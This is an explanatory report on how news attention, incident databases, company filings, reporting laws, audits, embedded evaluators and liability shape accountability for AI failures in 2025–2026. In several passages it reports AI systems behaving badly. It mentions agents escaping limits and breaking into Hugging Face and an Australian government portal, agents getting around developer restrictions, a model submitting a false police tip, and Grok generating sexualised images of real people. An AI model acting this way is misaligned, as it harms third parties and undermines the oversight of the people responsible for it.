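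OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" in their handling of sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

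The same day, the authorities arrested a different OpenAI employee, an engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

The timing is weak evidence of a plan, even though it was a Friday and each story could distract from the others. Two companies that make announcements in the same working week, and choose the day independently, will pick the same day one time in five. The authorities, not the companies, normally decide when to arrest someone. To judge whether either company timed its news, we would need to know when Anthropic finished its report and when OpenAI decided on the dismissals.

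All three stories received coverage, but ranking them would require counts of articles and broadcast minutes over the following days. The two OpenAI stories could have drawn attention to each other, because both concerned confidential information and the company's relations with its staff. Readers who skimmed the headlines might also have confused them and assumed that the researchers were involved with the recording device. Anthropic's report was long and technical, and the false police tip gave journalists a simpler way to introduce it. Fortune built an article around the tip, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

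The follow-up differed more clearly. Anthropic voluntarily suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Philadelphia police, whose system had marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", but their criticism did not oblige Anthropic to do anything. The dismissed researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the affair had discouraged open disagreement about safety at OpenAI. The engineer faced a criminal charge and pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November. Prosecutors could bring that case regardless of how much attention it received, because secretly recording people was already illegal.

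## Which AI harms are noticed, disclosed and answered

Google's break-ins became public through a newspaper, and nobody can count the similar incidents that the press missed. Researchers studying how often AI developers face consequences need a list of AI failures, and the available lists come mostly from press reports.

### What incident databases leave out

The AI Incident Database is one of the largest of these lists. Contributors submit published reports, mainly news articles, of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed someone, and editors review them. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). An incident is added only if a journalist writes about it, almost always in English, and someone then submits the article. Most incidents that reach the news are never added.

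This makes the database a poor tool for measuring displacement. Suppose 100 AI failures happen in quiet weeks and 100 similar ones in busy weeks, and journalists cover 60 of the first group and 40 of the second. Even if contributors submit every article, the database will hold only 100 of the 200 incidents. A researcher who relied on it might conclude that AI fails less often in busy weeks.

Comparing how often regulators responded would also be misleading, because the 40 failures reported in busy weeks would tend to be more striking than the 60 reported in quiet weeks. Regulators might therefore respond to them more often. Busy news would then seem to increase follow-up, even if every company whose failure went unreported had escaped a penalty. Eisensee and Strömberg avoided this problem because their list of disasters did not depend on what American television had covered.

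The number of articles in an entry also doesn't show how much attention the incident received. Entries contain between 1 and 58 articles, but a single contributor often submits most of the articles in an entry. One contributor told Richards and colleagues that they stopped searching when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

### Which incidents drew a response

The database can still help researchers study what followed the incidents it contains. In 2023 its editors began tagging reports that seemed to include a response from the system's developer or its deployer, the organisation that put it to use. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues read all the coverage of those 48 incidents and compared the incidents with similar ones that had no tagged response.

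Only five of the 163 reports met the database's definition of a response, which requires the organisation to acknowledge the incident publicly and on its own initiative. The others mostly contained reactions from victims, campaigners and legislators, or companies' replies to journalists, which often blamed someone else.

Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. Incidents in which both the developer and the deployer were unknown made up 9.4% of all incidents and 29% of those with responses. Most of these involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio.

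At a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, students circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates in 2023. Parents organised meetings, the police investigated, and one victim and her mother lobbied in Washington. Two members of Congress then reintroduced a bill against such images. Richards and colleagues think the lack of any legal remedy helped mobilise people.

Existing law also seemed to matter. In seven of the study's incidents that drew a response, a company had harmed users of a system it both made and ran. Authorities held the company to account in three of these, in some cases under trading or data protection law. In the other four, the company mostly took only minor steps, such as issuing a statement or temporarily switching off a feature.

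Weaker evidence suggests that organisations get better treatment than individuals, but it comes from two incidents several years apart, which cannot establish a pattern. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016. When one of its systems later harmed another organisation, the company opened an investigation within a month.

These comparisons rest on only 48 incidents, and the database draws on the same press reports for both the incidents and the responses. If a company compensated a victim and no journalist reported it, the database would show no response. The study therefore suggests possible causes of follow-up, but it cannot show how much press coverage contributed.

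### AI incidents in companies' filings

In principle, investors have a source of information that does not depend on the day's news. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks in regular filings, and misleading statements can make them liable. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how well these filings cover the harm AI does. They combined three incident databases and found 1,901 incidents involving a company that had filed reports before and after the event. They sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, then checked whether each company had disclosed the relevant type. AI models did most of the sorting, and their labels closely matched those of a person who checked 100 of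 the incidents.

For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not do so in its next report. For example, filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not cover the type of risk involved when changes to Google's search system cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80% in November 2024. They did cover the type involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die that same month.

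Companies have become much better at disclosing some kinds of harm, as the table shows.

| Kind of harm | Never disclosed, earlier incidents | Never disclosed, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 61% (2016–2019) | 19% |
| Discriminatory or toxic treatment of social groups | 85% (before 2024) | 3% |
| Damage to public information, democracy or the distribution of power | 99% (before 2024) | 96% |

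A company that lists many risks will match some incidents by chance. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the types of harm among each company's incidents within the same year. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed the relevant risk in advance for 54% of system failures and 29% of the broad social harms in the last row. They actually did so for 62% and 1%.

The most likely explanation is that nobody makes companies pay for the broad harms. People may be able to sue a company that violates their privacy, but damage to public debate rarely gives any one person a legal claim. Companies might instead be failing to disclose real financial risks. The researchers could not rule this out because they could not observe costs directly.

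Even companies that have disclosed a type of risk seldom say that the harm has happened. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves. Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 entries in the AI Incident Database to 21 US-listed companies and searched each company's main filings from the following 12 months for the individual incidents. Only four incidents (1.3%) were identifiable in the filings. Three more appeared only through a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit.

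Of the four incidents that could be identified in filings, two involved General Motors, one Zillow and one Meta. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its driverless taxi unit. Meta's disclosure concerned a lawsuit. None of the 57 incidents in which generative AI made an error could be identified in a filing.

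For 278 of the 307 incidents, the company's filings did include general language about a similar technology or a similar harm, but the language matched both in only 84 cases. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that leaving an incident out was not necessarily unlawful, since many incidents may have been too small to matter to investors. They searched only filings, so they would have missed any discussion of an incident on a company's website or in a call with analysts.

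### What silence does to investors

Every incident in these two studies had already appeared in the press or another public report, so attentive investors could have known about it. But an investor who missed the story because of other news would almost never find it in the company's next filing. Disclosure in filings would be most useful for incidents that journalists never discovered, which neither study could count.

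The materiality rule can also make displacement worse. Suppose a company's AI system wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants, and other news crowds out the only report about it. Investors would need to know about a fine, but if no regulator investigates and nobody sues, the failure costs the company little, and the company has no financial reason to mention the failure in its filings.

General warnings may also reduce the market penalty. Allmendinger and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues' finding that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors who have read a warning may be less surprised by the harm, or may already have allowed for it in the share price.

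Neither study covers private developers. This is a large gap, because the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Anthropic was also private until its shares began trading on 19 November 2026.

As a listed company, Anthropic must regularly report its material risks. Investors can sell its shares within minutes of bad news, so researchers can now run event studies on its incidents, and shareholders who think it misled them can sue. Nearly all of its business is AI, so it may be more like Tesla, which had warned of the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, than like Amazon, which had done so before 8 of 150.

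However, a stock market listing does not oblige a company to report every AI incident. The SEC requires companies to disclose material cyberattacks, but its rule concerns threats to a company's own systems and data, so it might not cover an AI agent that broke into somebody else's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Anthropic, like other giant companies, is also so large that all but its costliest failures would be hard to see in its share price.

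Having public shareholders could make a developer less open about incidents. Anthropic volunteered detailed accounts of its 2026 incidents before it had public shareholders. Its lawyers may now worry that a candid report will prompt a shareholder lawsuit, although hiding a serious incident could lead to a larger one.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

An AI failure can also lose attention to another AI story. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that such warnings distract from harm AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Nature* made this argument in an editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*: "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The UK House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic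 concerns must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

Critics argue that discussion of future AI risks distracts from present harms because time is limited. A committee that spends its only AI hearing of the month on future superintelligence cannot spend it on faulty benefit decisions. Extinction is also more dramatic than a biased algorithm, which helps it get news coverage. Some also say the subject suits AI companies because it draws attention away from the products they sell now.

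But concern about one subject can also bring scrutiny to a related one, as when Senator Hawley cited warnings about existential risk to support an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether hearing about AI's existential risks makes the public less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The first study then asked participants to rate what AI was capable of causing, the second asked how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter, and the third asked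 all three questions.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and by a smaller amount in the third that could have been due to chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

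One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter 0.42 points less on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051), and the larger third study found a slight change in the opposite direction. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. There is fairly good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation.

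The experiment provides much less evidence about newsrooms and legislatures. A survey respondent can give every risk a higher score, but an editor with one AI reporter has to choose which story to assign. The experiment also gave participants their headlines. If extinction stories displace others in real life, they do so before readers see any headlines, by keeping a story about a biased algorithm from being written or published. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

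Institutions' actions in 2023 give a mixed picture. President Biden's October executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs, although the risk of human extinction from AI had been in the news for months. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a larger grant than in earlier years. However, at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to catastrophe. The organisers said that other forums were better suited to discussing the harms AI was already causing.

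*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed English-language news coverage in 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024. Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories of AI risk, ahead only of environmental risk. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, found that right-leaning US outlets most often covered malicious uses of AI, while left-leaning ones concentrated on its social, economic and environmental effects.

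A low ranking does not rule out distraction, because extinction stories could still have replaced some other stories. Researchers could test this by comparing reporters and committees that take up extinction with similar ones that do not, to see whether the first group then does less work on present harms.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on or study AI policy. They tested how 1,063 people reacted to differently worded messages, but did not track their activism over time.

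### Steady concern and attention to one incident

Polls show little change in public concern about AI after the incidents of summer 2026, which suggests that the incidents did not alarm many people who were previously unworried. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of US adults told Pew Research Center in February that AI was moving too fast. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Bull (2026) reports that 64% gave a similar answer in October to the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The two polls were not identical, so comparing them could miss small changes, but a large rise in concern would probably be visible.

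Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. It also found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Even after a summer of news about AI agents escaping their limits, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents.

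None of these questions measures whether people had heard of the Hugging Face break-in or could name the company responsible. Someone who had worried about AI for years could give the same answer in September as in March, either because they missed the story or because they followed it closely and saw it as confirming what they already thought.

General concern can support some kinds of action even when no incident is in the news. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. A legislator can propose such standards at any time, knowing that they are popular. Concern may also help the next incident make the news, since editors know that readers are interested.

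Broad support for safety standards is less useful for punishing a specific failure. A voter who is worried about AI in general cannot demand a fine for a break-in they have never heard of, and a customer cannot leave the company responsible. Broad support also gives legislators no reason to act this month instead of next year, because people can tell a pollster that they want safety standards and still vote on the cost of living. Despite the 86% support, the main federal steps that autumn were voluntary.

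Steady concern is therefore more useful for getting rules adopted before a failure than for securing a penalty after one. Even then, an organisation or a politician must turn that concern into a specific demand and keep pressing for it.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI develops, posted the results publicly, and some of the images showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

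Authorities in several countries responded to Grok within days, despite a great deal of other news. On 3 January, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That month, the Iranian government also violently suppressed mass protests, and President Trump renewed his demand for Greenland.

| Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| 2 January | India's technology ministry gives X 72 hours to report on what it is doing |
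| 2 January | French prosecutors widen an existing investigation of X |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia temporarily block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opens a formal investigation |
| 13 January | The US Senate passes a bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make them |
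| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 3 February | French authorities search X's offices in Paris |

X limited image generation on its site to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January, after the two blocks and the start of Ofcom's investigation, it said it would stop Grok on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. The order of events suggests that governments influenced the decision, although advertisers and bad publicity may have too.

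These countries were all exposed to much of the same world news, so that news cannot easily explain why their responses differed. Their legal powers explain more. Indonesia and Malaysia could block Grok at once and restore it when they were satisfied with X's promises, and both did so within about three weeks. Ofcom and the European Commission usually have to investigate before they can impose a penalty, but they can threaten much larger fines. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and the Commission up to 6%.

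The United States had no equivalent federal regulator. A 2025 law required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's complaint, but that duty did not begin until May 2026. The Senate's bill still needed House approval. American news was also especially crowded, with the operation in Venezuela and protests over a fatal shooting by an immigration officer in Minneapolis. This may have reduced the pressure on Congress, but weaker federal powers would have limited the response even in a quiet news month.

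Some authorities were already scrutinizing X, as California's regulators had been with Cruise. The European Commission had fined X €120 million in December for breaking other rules, and the French investigation had begun in 2025. A new failure at X therefore did not have to become widely known before officials would look at the company.

The images were also hard to miss. Victims could find them in replies to their own posts, and any journalist or official with an account could check whether Grok was still making them. New examples appeared every hour, so the story did not depend on one day's coverage. As in Westfield, the victims were identifiable people with an obvious grievance, but this time they also knew which company had supplied the tool.

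Abuse is harder to detect when someone makes the images in private. After X announced its restrictions, journalists found that Grok's separate app would still undress people in photographs. A woman may never find out that a stranger has edited her picture there, in which case she cannot complain to a regulator. Officials then depend on researchers and reporters to discover the problem, and on other news not crowding out their findings.

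## Rules that make follow-up depend less on public attention

Officials can depend less on reporters, researchers and quiet news days when rules set reporting deadlines, require routine audits, give outside evaluators standing access to a company, or impose liability for harm. Each kind of rule protects a different step between a failure and a penalty, but still needs attention at some other step.

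### Reporting deadlines

A deadline protects disclosure because it applies whatever else is in the news and limits how long a company can wait for a convenient day. Some companies seem to time their disclosures this way, and Foerderer and Schuetz recommend giving them as little freedom over the date as possible, according to the Technical University of Munich.

An invented example shows how much the length of a deadline matters. Suppose one day in ten is a very busy news day, days are independent of one another, and the company can tell in advance which days will be busy. The chance that a deadline of *n* days includes at least one very busy day is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

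| Days allowed (invented example) | Chance of at least one very busy day |
|---|---|
| 3 | 27% |
| 15 | 79% |
| 30 | 96% |

A company that ignored the news would announce on a very busy day 10% of the time. A company looking for a very busy day could raise this to 27% if it had three days to choose from, and would almost always find one if it had 30.

In practice, busy days tend to cluster, as during a war or an election, so fewer windows contain one. If they came in runs of five but were just as common overall, the three chances would be about 13%, 32% and 50%. A longer deadline would still give the company many more opportunities.

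Existing deadlines also differ in which event triggers them and who receives the report. The table compares EU data protection law and a US securities rule with three state laws on AI: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), with text from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

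| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | 72 hours | The company becomes aware of a data breach | The regulator, and also the people affected if the risk to them is high |
| US securities rule | Four business days | A listed company decides that a cyberattack on it is material | The public |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | An AI developer discovers a critical safety incident | A state emergency office, in confidence |
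| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that such an incident has happened | An office in the state's financial regulator, in confidence |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer has good reason to believe that such an incident has happened | The state emergency agency and the attorney general, in confidence |

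All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They also let developers amend a report, which partly addresses the complaint that short deadlines force companies to report before they understand what happened.

A company can give itself more time to report by being slow to reach the conclusion that starts the reporting period. This is a particular risk under the securities rule because deciding whether an attack is material takes judgement, although the rule forbids unreasonable delay. New York and Illinois reduce the risk by starting the period once the developer has the relevant facts, even if it has not yet reached the conclusion.

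Of these rules, only the securities rule makes every report public. The state AI laws set deadlines for reporting an incident to the authorities, but a developer that has reported in confidence can still choose when, or whether, to tell the public. California sets no deadline for a public announcement, so the 79% figure for a 15-day window understates a developer's freedom to time one there.

Confidentiality makes sense because a public report might reveal a security flaw before anyone has fixed it, and companies may write more frankly for a regulator than for the press. But if the state office ignores a report, nobody outside will know there was anything to investigate. The states will produce yearly reports with anonymised information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Legislators will then learn about incidents that journalists never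 found, but they won't know which company to question.

The larger weakness is that the state laws cover very few incidents. They count an event as a critical safety incident if it involves one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
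- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no AI agent's escape has clearly met this definition. The break-in at Hugging Face did not kill or injure anyone. OpenAI's agents got around its restrictions, but it is debatable whether they deceived the company and made a catastrophe materially more likely, and the developer makes that judgment first.

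Without a clear duty to report, companies decide for themselves when to do so. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The EU's AI Act imposes a broader duty on developers of the most powerful models, who must report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, but the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in, since the law's definition arguably leaves out break-ins that cause no serious harm. The European Commission says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not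 binding.

### Routine audits

An audit can find a failure that the company has missed or kept quiet about. Like what McCubbins and Schwartz call "police-patrol" oversight, it goes ahead even if nobody has raised an alarm.

Illinois is the only state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, a developer must hire an outside auditor every year if it had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and trains models above a certain size. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's premises.

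The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has met the law's transparency requirements and followed its own published safety framework, so a developer could pass with a weak framework. But the framework must explain how the developer identifies serious incidents, which gives the auditor a reason to ask how it searches its records. Anthropic searched its test records for break-ins only after OpenAI's announcement. An auditor who asked about such searches every year could prompt one without a scandal at another company.

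The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. In the invented example, a 30-day window contained a very busy news day 96% of the time, so a developer could probably release a bad audit on such a day. A fixed publication date would remove that choice. The state also receives a redacted copy, but the developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can. If the auditor finds a violation, the attorney general still has to decide whether to sue.

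Six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors by 31 December 2026. Those auditors should start work a year before Illinois requires any. Fischer and Presta report that the companies committed to four layers of controls and audits. According to Reuters, minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may be hired before they know what standards to apply.

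The accord sets no fine for a company that drops its auditor. But such a company might face more than bad publicity. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the administration had strongly implied it would restrict product releases by companies that did not cooperate.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor who visits once a year may miss a problem that appears and disappears between visits. An evaluator who works inside the company has a better chance of seeing it, and may hear about it from staff before the company decides what to disclose.

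In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its own employees. It compared the six to resident bank examiners, the government inspectors who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

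Even narrow redactions can remove the evidence that matters most. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers had to trust METR's conclusion without seeing much of the evidence behind it.

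OpenAI's right to ask for delays may also let it influence timing. An evaluator can refuse, but one who wants the agreement renewed may hesitate to do so often.

The comparison with bank examiners is limited because an examiner who finds a serious problem works for an agency that can order the bank to fix it. METR can tell Anthropic's management and publish a report, but then it depends on someone else to act. Evaluators therefore do well at making sure problems are found and disclosed, but do little to make sure companies are penalized. They also depend more on news coverage than regulators do, because publicity is their main way to pressure a company that ignores them.

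Their access also depends on the company's agreement, as does employees' willingness to speak to them. Employees at OpenAI may have become less willing after it dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers. An agreement protects the access and these conversations only while the company wants it to continue, but a law could protect them even after that.

### The case for strict liability

Liability protects the last step in follow-up, the penalty, by letting victims make a company pay even if no regulator acts. Ordinary negligence law requires the victim to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes the company pay for the harm however careful it was. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who is responsible for anyone the tiger hurts.

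American courts already impose strict liability for activities such as blasting with dynamite, which remain dangerous even when everyone is careful. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, the law professor Keith Porcaro (2026) argues for extending this rule to advanced AI. He says it poses a similar risk to computer systems, since developers themselves say that their safeguards are imperfect. Juries would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field that changes every few months. Companies would also have a reason to invest in better safeguards, because they could no longer leave other people to bear the costs.

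Politicians took up AI liability in autumn 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. A bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). By mid-October, the Trump administration had also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which raised the question of who would pay (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

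Existing law offers less support for strict liability than its advocates would like. Porcaro acknowledges that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, whereas most AI break-ins have involved data. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts would impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts saw AI as socially useful. Product law has also become less strict. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that an influential 1998 guide for American judges replaced strict liability for badly designed products with a test closer to negligence, which weighs a design's risks against its usefulness.

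In October, Kahn reported three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could restrict open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The second makes sense because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, yet might have to pay for what they do with it. The third is also plausible, because a developer that must pay when a bank misuses its model may prefer to offer banking services itself and control how the model behaves.

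Strict liability might not work because a company can pay only what it has. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, a larger one would cost its owners no more. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, which supports strict liability, accepts this limit and adds that nobody could sue over human extinction. Mandatory insurance could cover some losses that a company could not pay itself, but not the largest.

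Liability may also discourage disclosure. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) predicts that company lawyers will push for less candour, because a frank warning can help a plaintiff prove that the company foresaw the danger. Strict liability should weaken this incentive somewhat, since the plaintiff no longer has to prove carelessness, but knowledge of the danger can still lead to punitive damages. A clear reporting duty would also help, because lawyers could not advise the company to stay silent. But if its definitions were as narrow as those in the state laws, lawyers could often advise that the duty does not apply.

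### How a lawsuit proceeds without headlines

A lawsuit follows its own timetable, whether or not journalists are interested. Once someone files it, the company must respond or risk losing by default. If the judge lets the case continue, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. The judge sets deadlines, and the case goes to trial unless the parties settle or the judge ends it early.

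A lawsuit first needs a plaintiff who knows they were harmed and by whom. Hugging Face did not know whom to sue until OpenAI came forward, and the organisations that Anthropic reached did not know they had a reason to sue anyone. Liability for hidden failures therefore depends on disclosure rules or news coverage.

The plaintiff must then prove harm and connect it to the company. That can be difficult when an AI system is hard to understand, but a court does not always need to examine how the system works. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. Laws written for human hackers are harder to apply to AI systems. The main US computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally gained access without permission, and Fischer and Presta argue that there is no clear culprit when an AI system acts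 by itself.

Someone also has to pay for the case. Many American lawyers work for a share of any award, so they look for large losses or many people with similar claims. A break-in that exposes only the answers to a test may not be worth suing over, even if it reveals a serious danger. When the claims are large enough, payouts can far exceed regulators' fines. Anthropic paid authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, as VandeHei and Allen note, while the maximum fine for a first violation of the New York and Illinois AI laws is $1 million. But that case was easier to bring because authors could identify their own books and copyright law already gave them a claim.

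A simplified calculation shows how these needs combine:

expected payment = harm × P(victim finds out) × P(victim sues) × P(victim wins)

Suppose a failure does $10 million of harm and each of the three probabilities, given the step before it, is 50%. The company's expected payment is then $1.25 million. If strict liability raises the chance of winning to 90%, the expected payment rises to $2.25 million. But if other news then halves the chance that the victim finds out, it falls to about $1.1 million, which is less than before the law changed. Stricter liability and better disclosure therefore work best together.

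Public attention can still help a case. Other victims may learn from a news report that they have a claim, or a state attorney general may take an interest. Axios reports that more than a dozen attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in. The attorneys general can investigate under existing consumer protection, privacy or computer crime laws, and preserving the documents keeps them available after news coverage fades.

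### Do these rules need public attention too?

The most serious objection to relying on such rules is that legislators usually pass, fund and enforce them because the public is paying attention. If so, the rules would be missing or weak in the cases where other news had distracted the public.

The three state laws only partly support the objection that legislators need a scandal before they act, because all three came before the AI break-ins that companies disclosed from July 2026. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Illinois legislature had passed SB 315 by 29 May, with broad support from both parties (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). After months of publicity about the break-ins, still no federal law clearly required companies to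 report them.

California's history also shows that attention is not enough. An earlier bill, SB 1047, attracted massive media and lobbying attention, according to MultiState (2025), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the veto led to an expert working group. SB 53 passed a year after the veto, and the publicity around SB 1047 may have made that possible. General public concern about AI, which does not depend on any one incident, could have helped all three laws.

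The objection is stronger when applied to the laws' contents. The original RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, and required annual safety reviews, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. After the legislature passed it, Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The compromise cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. For the smallest company the law treats as a large developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. In California, a July 2025 version of SB 53 required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly, but the final law did not.

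Few voters follow late negotiations over a bill's text, so these changes fit the finding that members of Congress side more with their donors when the public is distracted. But Newsom vetoed SB 1047 amid heavy publicity, so more attention might not have saved the stronger provisions.

Funding is better protected because New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running their laws. The responsible offices therefore depend less on whether legislators are still interested when they set the budget. This removes one common way for a law to become ineffective after the public loses interest, though the offices may still not hire enough people with the right skills.

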